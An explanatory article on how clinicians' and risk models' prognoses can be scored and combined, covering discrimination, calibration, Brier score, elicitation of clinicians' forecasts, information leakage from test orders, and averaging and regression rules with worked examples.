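# Combining clinicians' and models' prognoses, and when the combination beats both

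## What is being combined and how it is scored

A prognosis is a forecast of what will happen to a patient, such as whether she will die, how long she will live, or whether she will get seriously worse in hospital (known as deterioration). Doctors and nurses make these forecasts every day, and risk models produce them too. A risk model is any formula or trained algorithm that turns a patient's data into a probability of some outcome, from a score that a doctor adds up on paper to a neural network running on a hospital's servers. Where a hospital has both kinds of forecast, they will sometimes differ for the same patient, and one way to handle this is to combine them.

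In an invented example, a 78-year-old woman is on a surgical ward with a blocked bowel and a chest infection. The hospital's model estimates her risk of dying or going to intensive care within 24 hours at 10%. The doctor who has just examined her estimates it at 40%.

The patient's care depends heavily on which figure is closer to the truth. At 40%, the doctor would want an intensive care bed tonight, because late transfers lead to more illness and death (Kotula, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*). At 10%, the bed may do more good for someone else. The surgeon needs to know whether the patient would survive an operation, which is a question about the next month more than the next day. If her chances are poor whatever anyone does, the palliative care team, who treat symptoms and help patients plan for the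 end of life, should meet her soon. Models already exist for some of these choices. *Routine ICU Surveillance after Brain Tumor Surgery* describes one that identifies patients who need an intensive care bed after such an operation, with a responsible physician making the decision.

### What each forecaster knows

The model's inputs are data the hospital has recorded. Kotula and colleagues built such models with data from ward patients in Chicago and tested them in Wisconsin. Their 55 basic inputs were demographic details, vital signs, laboratory results and entries from nurses' charts.

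The doctor has most of that information too, and at the bedside can also hear that the patient is breathing harder than she was an hour ago, ask how she managed at home last winter, and learn that she does not want a ventilator. Her wishes affect the forecast as well as the plan, since a patient who refuses intensive care is unlikely to be transferred there.

*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a 2015 review, listed 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry, including agitation, a change in behaviour and the look in a patient's eyes. Seven of the studies it covered reported worry before the vital signs got worse. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reports that many hospitals' warning systems therefore let a nurse call for help on worry alone, even when the other markers look normal. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (*The fifth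 vital sign?*, 2019) had nurses at the Mayo Clinic score their worry from shift to shift, on the reasoning that models built on the patient record may miss what nurses know.

To test whether clinicians have information that a model lacks, researchers can take patients with identical model inputs and check whether clinicians can still tell them apart. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, did this with 2,893 emergency patients who had bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score for the condition uses nine inputs, and the patients fell into 669 groups with the same nine values. Most groups were far too small to analyse individually, so the researchers also grouped patients by the score itself. At most values of the score, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still predicted who would come to harm. A model with access to the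 whole record is harder to improve on than a nine-input score, though Alur and colleagues found that the doctors also added something to a broader class of simple decision trees.

A model's forecast can also draw on clinicians' judgment. A blood test in the middle of the night appears in the record because somebody was worried enough to order it, and a model can learn from the order without using the result. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only demographic details, facts known at admission and the first day's billing charges, with no test results or vital signs. For death in hospital, these models reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the published benchmark, which used the full record. (AUC is a measure of ranking, explained below, on which 0.5 is guessing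 and 1 is perfect.) Much of a model's accuracy may therefore come from what doctors already suspected, so it would be a mistake to treat the model's and the clinicians' forecasts as independent.

Newer models also draw on free text, with uneven gains. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) argues that notes contain observations and reasoning that never reach the structured fields. But when Kotula and colleagues added medical terms from the notes to their ward model, it ranked patients no better than before. Stronger evidence comes from an AI agent that chooses which records to read, including imaging reports. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared it with three intensive care clinicians on 72 cases, and it ranked patients by risk of death about as well as they did. The clinicians also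 worked from records and never met the patients, so the comparison doesn't show what an examination would have added. The agent and the clinicians tended to be wrong on the same cases. In 20 of the 33 cases where the agent's 90-day forecast was wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong as well.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has given five patients a probability of death, and everyone now knows what happened.

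| Patient | Forecast risk of death | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | died | 0.16 |
| B | 0.40 | survived | 0.16 |
| C | 0.30 | died | 0.49 |
| D | 0.20 | survived | 0.04 |
| E | 0.10 | survived | 0.01 |

**Discrimination** is how well the forecasts rank the patients who died above those who lived. The usual measure is the **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient who had the outcome got a higher forecast than a random patient who did not. Here, patients A and C died and three patients survived, which makes six pairs. A ranks above all three survivors and C above two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. For forecasts of survival time, the same idea applies to the order in which patients die, as the guide *Developing clinical prediction models* explains.

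The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every forecast in the table would leave it at 0.83 but cut patient A's stated risk from 60% to 30%. Forecasts therefore also need **calibration**, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients at a stated risk of 20%, about 20 should die; if 35 do, the forecaster is underestimating risk. A cruder check compares total observed and expected deaths. The five forecasts in the table add up to 1.6 expected deaths, and 2 were observed, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.25, though five patients are too few to judge calibration.

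A forecaster can be good at discrimination and poor at calibration, or the reverse. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its AUC in 894 women was 0.91, which is very good, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Researchers used to neglect calibration. In *Reporting performance of prognostic models in cancer*, Mallett, Royston and colleagues (2010) reviewed 47 papers from 2005 that introduced new models. Sixteen reported some validation, and only two of those assessed calibration in the validation data.

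The **Brier score** depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. The last column of the table averages 0.17. A forecaster who knew only that two in five patients die, and so forecast 0.40 for every patient, would score 0.24.

Other measures need a threshold, a risk above which a patient counts as high risk. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues use 10%. At that level the model flagged 578 of the 894 women. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Among the 316 women it left unflagged, 20 had cancer and 296 did not. From the four counts come:

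- **Sensitivity**, the share of women with cancer whom the model flagged: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- **Specificity**, the share of women without cancer whom it left alone: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- **Positive predictive value**, the share of flagged women who had cancer: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- **F1**, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value: 0.82.

F1 is common in machine learning but a poor guide in medicine. It leaves out the 296 women whom the model correctly classified as having benign tumours. If a benign tumour is treated as the thing to detect, the same classifications score 0.76. F1 also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, whereas a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each woman with cancer who gets one. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version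 of the guidance, applies two tests to 32 measures, and F1 is the only one to fail both. The tests are that the true probabilities should get the best expected score, and that a measure should either leave out the costs of errors or count them properly.

Net benefit is the proportion of patients who are true positives minus the proportion who are false positives, with the false positives weighted by the odds at the threshold, here one ninth. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91, but its net benefit at this threshold is 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.43 from giving every woman the major operation, which requires no model.

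Rare outcomes make all these measures harder to interpret. One of the best ward models that Kotula and colleagues built had an AUC of 0.870. Set to flag the riskiest 5% of observations, it caught 52% of the deteriorations, but only 12.5% of its flags were right, or seven false alarms for every true one. Kotula and colleagues conclude that AUC can make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. Van Calster and colleagues reject that criticism, and they seem to be right, because AUC measures ranking and the burden of false alarms needs its own figure. The Brier score is more misleading here. The percentages above imply that deterioration followed only about 1.2% of observations. Forecasting 1.2% for every observation, with no information about individual patients, would therefore score roughly 0.012, about as good as the 0.011 to 0.012 that Kotula and colleagues report as a sign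 of good calibration.

The **log-odds** of a probability p, which will matter for combining forecasts, is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39 and 80% has +1.39. Evidence adds up on this scale, which is why logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses it. A finding that quadruples the odds adds 1.39 whatever the patient's starting risk, raising a risk of 20% to 50%, or 50% to 80%. The scale also stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so moving from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, four times as much as moving from 50% to 60%.

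When a forecast guides treatment, all of these measures can give a harmful forecast a good score. A doctor who expects a patient to die may hold back the treatment that would have saved her, and the forecast then scores as correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after a hospital adopts it while patients do worse because of it. For the woman on the surgical ward, her doctor's forecast can affect the outcome even more directly, because the outcome includes going to intensive care and her doctor has a say in whether she goes.

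### Pooling, advice and routing

People speak loosely of "combining" a doctor and a model, and they may mean any of three arrangements.

In **pooling**, the doctor and the model forecast separately, and a fixed rule merges their forecasts without any discussion. A plain average of 40% and 10% gives the woman a risk of 25%, while averaging on the log-odds scale gives 21%.

In **advice**, the doctor sees the model's 10% and then makes the final forecast, which can be any number. The doctor might stay at 40%, come down to 30%, or go up to 50% after realising that nobody has entered the latest blood pressure.

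In **routing**, a rule sends each case to one forecaster or the other, so the answer for this woman is either 10% or 40%. In an example from diagnosis by Bao and colleagues, an agent kept the 269 of 546 emergency admissions in which its confidence was highest, and got 98.5% of them right. The remaining cases, which contained 67 of its 71 errors, would go to a clinician. The study did not measure how well clinicians would have done with that harder half.

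The distinction matters because results from one arrangement do not carry over to another. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 106 experiments on people working with AI, and in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The literature on human–AI teams is therefore almost entirely about advice. We can learn little from it about how a simple average would have performed, unless the experimenters also recorded each person's forecast before showing them the machine's.

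### Synergy and augmentation

Vaccaro and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of success. **Augmentation** means the combination is more accurate than the human alone. **Synergy** means it is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone.

Suppose doctors reach an AUC of 0.70 on a set of patients and a model reaches 0.80. When the doctors can see the model's forecasts, they reach 0.76. A paper could truthfully report that AI helped the doctors, but the model's forecasts alone would still have been better. The combination would show synergy only if the doctors' AUC with the model's help were above 0.80.

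People and AI together outperform either alone on some tasks but not others. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying bird pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The hotel-review result shows augmentation without synergy, which is also the average pattern across the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since collected in *AutoAnalysis*.

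Augmentation still matters where law or ethics requires a human to decide, because the model can't be used alone. The decision whether to combine at all should rest on whether the combination beats the better of the clinician and the model. Which of the two is better can depend on the measure. A model that ranks patients well but predicts probabilities that are far too low may beat the doctor on AUC and lose on Brier score, so a study should specify its measure before reporting which is better.

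Many papers call synergy "complementarity". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a team error below the smaller of the two separate errors, and note that Vaccaro and colleagues mean the same thing by synergy. They also point out that a team can meet this definition even if its error is only slightly smaller, or is still large.

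*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter definition of complementarity, which compares the team with the better forecast for each patient separately. Suppose the doctor's errors on two patients are 0 and 4 and the model's are 4 and 0, so both average 2. A team with an error of 1 on each patient beats both on average, but for each patient it does worse than the better forecast, which had no error. Ferrario argues that an average can hide this, and that it matters where single cases are serious.

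No form of averaging can pass the stricter test when the outcome is yes or no. The better forecast is the higher one if the patient dies and the lower one if she lives, and an average never falls outside the two, so it can at best match the better one. Routing can also at best match it, by picking the better forecast every time. A hospital cannot do that, because nobody knows in advance whether the 10% or the 40% will turn out closer. It can rely on the doctor for every patient or on the model for every patient, so a combination is worth using if it beats the better of those two policies.

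## Collecting a clinician's prognosis

To learn whether a combined forecast beats both the doctor's and the model's, a hospital needs both forecasts for the same patients. It can run the model on old records at any time. But a doctor's forecast exists only if somebody asked for it before the outcome was clear, and how they asked limits how the answer can be used later.

### Whom to ask, and when

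*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts for 1,833 patients with advanced, incurable cancer whom palliative care teams in England and Wales had recently taken on. The data came from a larger project, the second Prognosis in Palliative care Study (PiPS2), in which an estimated 431 doctors and 777 nurses took part. Half of the patients died within about 45 days.

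The attending doctor and nurse made separate forecasts for each patient. The nurse had assessed the patient that day in 71% of cases and the doctor in 53%, and in 13% of cases the doctor had never met the patient. The doctors' probabilities were still slightly more accurate, so the clinician who saw the patient most recently isn't necessarily the best one to ask.

A hospital that can ask both a doctor and a nurse for a prognosis should record each answer separately. In PiPS2, when the two disagreed about whether a patient had days, weeks or months to live, they discussed the case and agreed on a joint answer. If only the joint answer had been recorded, nobody could later check whether the nurse had been right before giving way, or weight the nurse's forecast separately. PiPS2 did keep the separate answers, but it did not identify the clinicians, so the researchers had to guess who had made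 each forecast from age, gender, seniority, profession and workplace. With data like that, a hospital could not reliably correct for one doctor's habitual optimism.

What a clinician knows about a patient depends on when they are asked for a prognosis. In the Netherlands, a GP or specialist usually telephones the hospital before sending a patient to the emergency department. In *Acute internal medicine physicians' clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral*, van Dam, Lasso Peña and colleagues (2024) had ten experienced physicians in Maastricht write down their forecasts during or straight after the call. The patients arrived a median of 54 minutes later, and the physicians could not change their answers. Their forecasts of death within 31 days had an AUC of 0.73. This is within the 0.71 to 0.77 range that van Dam and colleagues cite from studies of doctors working in hospital,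 though those studies had different patients and sometimes different outcomes. Only 30 of the 333 patients died, so the true AUC could plausibly be from 0.64 to 0.81.

A forecast made this early lacks the findings of an examination. It also excludes the hospital's new test results, so it probably repeats less of the information a model will use. But comparing the two is unfair to the physician if the model runs on the next morning's data, so both forecasts should be made at the same time.

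### Which outcome, and over how long

The two forecasts also have to be about the same event. For the woman on the surgical ward, the doctor's 40% and the model's 10% both refer to death or intensive care within 24 hours. If someone had asked the doctor only how likely the patient was to deteriorate, the 40% might have covered her whole stay, and averaging it with the model's figure would have made no sense.

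Some outcomes are partly the clinician's own decision. The Maastricht physicians also forecast whether each patient would be admitted, with an AUC of 0.72. In 39% of cases, the physician who took the call later planned the patient's treatment, and so was to some extent forecasting their own behaviour. Van Dam and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy in those cases, but there were only 130. Death depends less on the clinician's decisions, although treatment decisions affect it too.

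PiPS2 shows how the time horizon matters. Clinicians estimated each patient's probability of surviving to six time points, four of which appear below. The last column gives the Brier score for a forecast that assigns every patient the overall survival rate.

| Horizon | Patients who survived | Doctors' mean forecast | Doctors' Brier score | Nurses' Brier score | Brier score from overall rate alone |
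|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97.5% | 95.5% | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| 7 days | 86.3% | 83.2% | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.118 |
| 30 days | 60.3% | 58.2% | 0.169 | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| 60 days | 43.2% | 43.1% | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.245 |

The doctors were most informative about the coming week. Their Brier score was 34% lower than the last column at one day, 41% lower at seven days and 25% lower at 60 days. Stone and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves as death gets nearer. The raw Brier scores do fall steeply at short horizons, but so does the last column, as happens whenever an outcome is rare.

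### The format of the answer

The simplest format is a yes-or-no question. Doctors who look after seriously ill patients often ask themselves the **surprise question**: "Would I be surprised if this patient died within a year?" If the answer is "no", the patient may need palliative care. The question is quick and doesn't require a numerical estimate.

Owusuaa, van der Padt-Pruijsten and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a Clinical Prediction Model for 1-Year Mortality*, asked the clinicians of 867 patients with advanced cancer in six Dutch hospitals whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. The clinicians answered "no" for 52% of the patients. Of those patients, 63% died within the year, compared with 18% of the patients for whom the answer was "yes". The clinicians had answered "no" for 80% of the patients who died.

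A rule for combining forecasts can do little more with such an answer than treat it as 63% or 18%. A patient whom the doctor expects to die next month gets the same 63% as one who might just fail to last the year. Owusuaa and colleagues made up for some of this lost detail by adding other data. They measured ranking with the C statistic, a version of the AUC for survival times:

| Information used | C statistic |
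|---|---|
| Surprise question alone | 0.69 |
| Clinical characteristics alone | 0.70 |
| Laboratory values alone | 0.71 |
| Surprise question and clinical characteristics | 0.76 |
| Surprise question and laboratory values | 0.77 |
| All three | 0.78 |

The clinician's one-word answer therefore added 0.06 to either kind of data. In the full model, patients whose clinician answered "no" still died at 3.5 times the rate of otherwise similar patients whose clinician answered "yes", and no other item came close. The gain for a single yes-or-no decision was much smaller. At a 40% risk threshold, the full model correctly identified 76% of the patients who died and 72% of those who survived, compared with 80% and 68% for the surprise question alone.

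The same clinician who answered the surprise question also rated how active, breathless and tired the patient was. A doctor who has just decided that a patient is dying may rate the patient's fatigue as worse, so the "clinical characteristics" may already have included some of the doctor's prognosis. A study measuring what the doctor's prognosis adds would do better to have someone else collect the other data.

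Asking clinicians to choose among several categories of survival time gives more detail than a yes-or-no question. In PiPS2, the doctor and nurse agreed on "days" (under two weeks), "weeks" (two to seven weeks) or "months" (two months or longer), and they were right for 61.9% of patients. Stone and colleagues compare this with the 33% expected from picking at random. Predicting "months" for everybody is a tougher comparison, as it would have been right 45% of the time. In 503 of their 697 wrong predictions, the clinicians overestimated how long the patient would live.

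The clinicians also chose from ten narrower categories, starting with "a week or less". When doctors chose that category they were right 77% of the time, and nurses 79%. But of the 251 patients who died within a week, doctors had put only 37% in that category and nurses 35%. These low percentages don't necessarily mean that clinicians fail to see most imminent deaths coming.

The same doctors' probabilities suggest otherwise. Their average forecast of survival to seven days was 83.2%, which implies about 308 deaths among the 1,833 patients, more than the 251 that occurred. Yet they put only 122 patients in the "week or less" category. A doctor who believes that a patient has a 40% chance of dying this week can reasonably answer "two weeks" when asked for a best guess, but that answer omits the 40%. Much of the low sensitivity thus seems to come from how the question was asked. This matters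 for combining forecasts because a model's 30% can be averaged with a doctor's 40% for the same patient, but not with "two weeks".

A predicted length of survival has the same weakness. Doctors expected 135 patients to live between three and four weeks. Of these, 18 did, 25 died in the first week and 20 were still alive after twelve weeks. To turn "three to four weeks" into a probability of dying by a given day, a researcher needs records of how long earlier patients with that prediction lived. Without those records, the predictions can still help to rank patients.

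Probabilities contain the most information, but clinicians don't always estimate them accurately. The Maastricht physicians ranked patients usefully but overestimated the risk of death on average. They also exaggerated the differences between high-risk and low-risk patients. Van Dam and colleagues think the physicians were leaving a safety margin. That is sensible when deciding whom to see first, but simply averaging their forecasts with a model's would carry the margin into the combined figure. With enough past outcomes, a statistician can shrink such forecasts to fit the data without changing the order of the patients, though a correction based on thirty deaths would be rough. No such correction can restore the detail lost by asking for a yes-or-no answer.

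Some researchers also ask clinicians how sure they are, which is a separate quantity from the probability and needs its own question.

### Before or after the model's forecast

If the doctor has already seen the model's forecast, it can influence the doctor's own prognosis. Suppose the surgical patient's doctor starts at 40%, sees the model's 10% and comes down to 25%. A rule that averages the two forecasts equally now gives 17.5%. Compared with averaging the original 40% and 10%, this gives the model three quarters of the weight instead of the intended half. The hospital can't correct this afterwards unless somebody wrote down the 40%.

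The safest order is to record the clinician's forecast, lock it, show the model's forecast and then ask again. The hospital can pool the first answer with the model's forecast, and the second answer shows how the clinician responded to that forecast. This adds one more question on a busy ward. Keeping the first answer free of any model's influence also takes some care, because many hospitals display a warning score on the patient's chart, and a clinician who has glanced at it has already seen a model's forecast.

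### Judgement built into a model

Asking clinicians for a prognosis takes time, and nurses already record a great deal. The developers of CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) therefore infer nurses' worry from what they do in the electronic record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. CONCERN counts how often nurses measure vital signs and comment on them, but ignores the values. It separates measurements at usual times from those at unusual times. It also uses the scheduled drugs that nurses withheld, the drugs they gave as needed, and the topics of their notes. Every hour it converts these data into a green, yellow or red score.

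Comments on oxygen levels show why this can work. Nurses told the researchers that they typically comment when they have to keep turning up a patient's oxygen to hold the reading steady. The reading looks normal, so a model that uses only the values would miss the decline.

Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with two standard scores based on vital signs, MEWS and NEWS. With all three in one statistical model, a high CONCERN score went with 6.7 times the event rate of a low one, compared with 1.7 for MEWS and 1.6 for NEWS. A red CONCERN score was also about as informative 48 hours before an event as a high MEWS or NEWS score was six hours before. These results somewhat overstate CONCERN's advantage, because the events included emergency team calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care as well as deaths. A nurse who is checking a patient more often because she is worried is also likely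 to call the team, so the score partly predicts the nurse's own actions.

A randomised trial then tested whether showing the score to staff helped patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* reports a 35.6% lower risk of death (the raw percentages imply a larger fall), 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

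The risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, however, was 24.9% higher than under usual care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such transfers among the outcomes the researchers hoped to reduce. CU Anschutz attributes the increase to staff acting sooner, and the fall in deaths makes that plausible. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system makes nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team.

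The trial is good evidence for the score, display and response together, but it can't show how accurate the score was or whether the score beat the nurses' own forecasts. The review *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* points out more generally that surveillance may help or fail because of any step from measurement to response, of which the algorithm is only one.

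*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 63,285 intensive care patients in American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. MEWS, a score based on vital signs, had an AUC of 0.67, and so did a model that used only how often nurses recorded observations. A model with both reached 0.71, and 26% of its warnings were right, compared with 12% for MEWS and 19% for the model based on nurses' activity. Some of the gain may have come from reweighting the vital signs, because the combined model was fitted with new weights for them while MEWS kept its standard points. A fairer test would have included a model with new weights for the vital signs alone.

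Inferring nurses' worry takes no extra work from them, unlike having them score it every shift. But it doesn't give the hospital a probability, a choice of which outcome to predict, or a nurse's forecast separate from the model's. If the hospital later asks the same nurse for her forecast and pools it with a CONCERN score, it will count much of her worry twice. A forecast from a doctor who hasn't spoken to the nurse is likely to add more information.

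Clinicians can also contribute before a model makes predictions for new patients. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) applied an algorithm to data on 24,508 intensive care patients and extracted 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. Each rule described a group of patients by a few features, such as being over 75 with low blood pressure and a poor score for consciousness. Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk on a five-point scale, from much lower than average to much higher, without seeing how many patients had died. This took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the groups by the clinicians' ratings and by the actual death rates, and looked for large gaps between the two rankings.

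Some of the gaps exposed faults in the data. The clinicians rated some patients with very low consciousness scores as in great danger, but these patients had died less often than expected. The database recorded the lowest possible score for anyone on a breathing tube, because staff could not assess their responses. Among patients with a low score, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. In other cases the clinicians were wrong, overestimating the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise fairly stable and underestimating the danger of some abnormal blood results.

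Gennatas and colleagues then rebuilt the model without the rules on which clinicians' assessments differed most from the data. The rebuilt model did slightly worse on new patients from the same database. It did better on later patients, and on the same patients after the database's managers had recoded their records, and its accuracy levelled off after about 400 training patients instead of 800. Removing more rules, to keep only the 53 with the closest agreement, lowered accuracy again. The clinicians' knowledge therefore helped when the data changed, which is common in hospitals, but all the patients came from one hospital.

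This method collects general medical knowledge once and applies it to every patient. The fifteen clinicians rated groups without meeting any patients, so their ratings can't reflect a change in one patient, such as a woman breathing harder than she was an hour ago. The doctor at the bedside can still add that information.

### When the record already contains the doctor's suspicion

The designers of CONCERN and expert-augmented learning deliberately put clinicians' judgement into their models. Most other models pick up some of it by accident, for example from a doctor's decision to order a blood test in the middle of the night. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied such effects across 272 types of laboratory test. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which a doctor orders a test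 predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. For example, according to Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count have, on average, better three-year survival than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour.

A model for predicting sepsis shows how much timing can matter. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers there checked the model's scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the test for a suspected blood infection. Those scores ranked patients who developed sepsis as higher risk than those who didn't only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model could identify these patients only after their doctors already suspected sepsis.

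Suppose a hospital combines that model's forecasts with its doctors' forecasts. A doctor suspects sepsis, puts the risk at 40% and orders a culture. The order raises the model's estimate to 40% too. The two forecasts agree because both come from the doctor's suspicion, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. If the suspicion is wrong, both forecasts are too high, and averaging them can't cancel the error.

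The overlap can also make the model lag behind the doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and gets a normal result. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still rate the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. The two forecasts then disagree because the model's forecast reflects a suspicion the doctor has since dropped.

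Leaving test orders out of the model's inputs does not fully solve the problem, because a result appears in the record only if somebody ordered the test. Replacing missing results with estimated values doesn't solve it either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used this method and acknowledges that its model could still partly detect which tests doctors had ordered.

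Timing is easier to control. The hospital can run the model on the record as it stood before the doctor examined the patient, and collect the doctor's forecast before anyone enters new orders. That day's suspicions then can't pass from one forecast to the other. The record will still contain the decisions of everyone who treated the patient earlier. To estimate how much those decisions matter, researchers can train a second model on clinicians' actions alone, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did with billing data, and measure how much better the full model performs.

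## Rules for combining two risk estimates

A hospital with separate forecasts of the same event from a doctor and a model needs a rule for combining them into one number. For the woman on the surgical ward, the doctor's estimate, c, is 40% and the model's, m, is 10%.

The **simple average** is (c + m)/2. It needs no past data and treats the doctor and the model as equally reliable. A **weighted average**, wc + (1 − w)m, allows for a difference in reliability. A hospital that has found its model more accurate might give the doctor's estimate a weight w of 0.3, which makes the combined risk 19%. The weight can also vary from patient to patient, depending on how certain each estimate is.

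**Log-odds pooling** averages the two estimates on the log-odds scale and converts the result back to a probability. For the woman this makes little difference, giving 21% instead of 25%. The scale matters most when one estimate is close to 0% or 100%. If the model's estimate had been 0.1%, the simple average would be 20% and the log-odds pool 2.5%. A hospital should therefore pool on this scale only if its forecasters' extreme probabilities have proved right. A forecast of exactly zero would force the pooled risk to zero, whatever the other forecast was.

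**Logistic regression** on both forecasts estimates the weights from past patients whose outcomes are known:

log-odds(p) = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds(c) + b₂ × log-odds(m)

The two weights, b₁ and b₂, don't have to add up to one, and the constant b₀ can correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. With invented values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.8 for the three coefficients, the woman's combined risk is 31%.

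Two further rules use a threshold and give a category instead of a probability. Under the **either-high rule**, a patient counts as high risk if the clinician's or the model's forecast reaches the threshold. Under the **both-high rule**, both forecasts must reach it.

| Rule | Calculation | Result for 40% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | (0.40 + 0.10)/2 | 25% |
| Weighted average, 0.3 on the doctor | 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.10 | 19% |
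| Log-odds pooling, equal weights | mean of −0.41 and −2.20 | 21% |
| Logistic regression, invented coefficients | 1.2 + 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.8 × (−2.20) | 31% |
| Either-high, threshold 20% | 40% is above it | high risk |
| Both-high, threshold 20% | 10% is below it | not high risk |

Regression, unlike averaging, can give a risk outside the range of the two forecasts. If the typical patient on the ward has a 5% risk, and the doctor and the model both put one patient at 20%, any average of the two is 20%. But if the two forecasts rest on partly different evidence, the patient has more signs of risk than either forecast reflects, and her true risk should be higher. The invented coefficients above give 32%. The correct figure would be 54% if the forecasts rested on entirely separate evidence, and 20% if they rested on the same evidence. Only past outcomes can show where a particular doctor and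 model fall between these two cases.

The threshold rules trade one kind of error for the other. Suppose the doctor and the model each flag 70% of the patients who deteriorate, and each correctly leave 90% of the others unflagged. If their mistakes are unrelated, the either-high rule catches 91% of the deteriorations but leaves only 81% of the other patients unflagged. The both-high rule catches 49% and leaves 99% unflagged. If the doctor and the model make the same mistakes, both rules give the original 70% and 90%. The either-high rule makes most sense where missing a patient does far more harm than an extra check, as on a hospital ward.

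### When an average beats the better forecaster

Whether averaging helps depends on how accurate the two forecasters are and how far they make the same mistakes. Call a forecast's error the difference between it and the patient's true risk. Assume that both forecasters are right on average, so their errors centre on zero. The better member's errors have standard deviation s₁, the weaker member's have standard deviation s₂, and the correlation between them is r. If the weaker member gets weight v, the variance of the combined error is:

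V = (1 − v)²s₁² + v²s₂² + 2v(1 − v)rs₁s₂

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight that makes V smallest:

v = s₁(s₁ − rs₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

Bates and Granger proposed finding weights from error variances and covariances in this way in 1969, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts. The fraction's denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless the forecasts never differ. The sign of v therefore depends on s₁ − rs₂, and **the weaker member gets a positive weight only if r is below s₁/s₂**.

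When all the weight is on the better member, moving a tiny share of it to the weaker one replaces some of the better member's own variance, s₁², with the covariance between the two, rs₁s₂. This lowers the variance of the combined estimate if the covariance is smaller than s₁². The weaker member's own variance hardly matters at first, because it is multiplied by the square of a tiny weight.

In the table, s₁ is 1 and r is 0.5. The better member alone has an error variance of 1, so a combination is worth using if its variance is below 1.

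| Weaker member's s₂ | Variance with equal weights | Best weight for the weaker member | Variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.00 |

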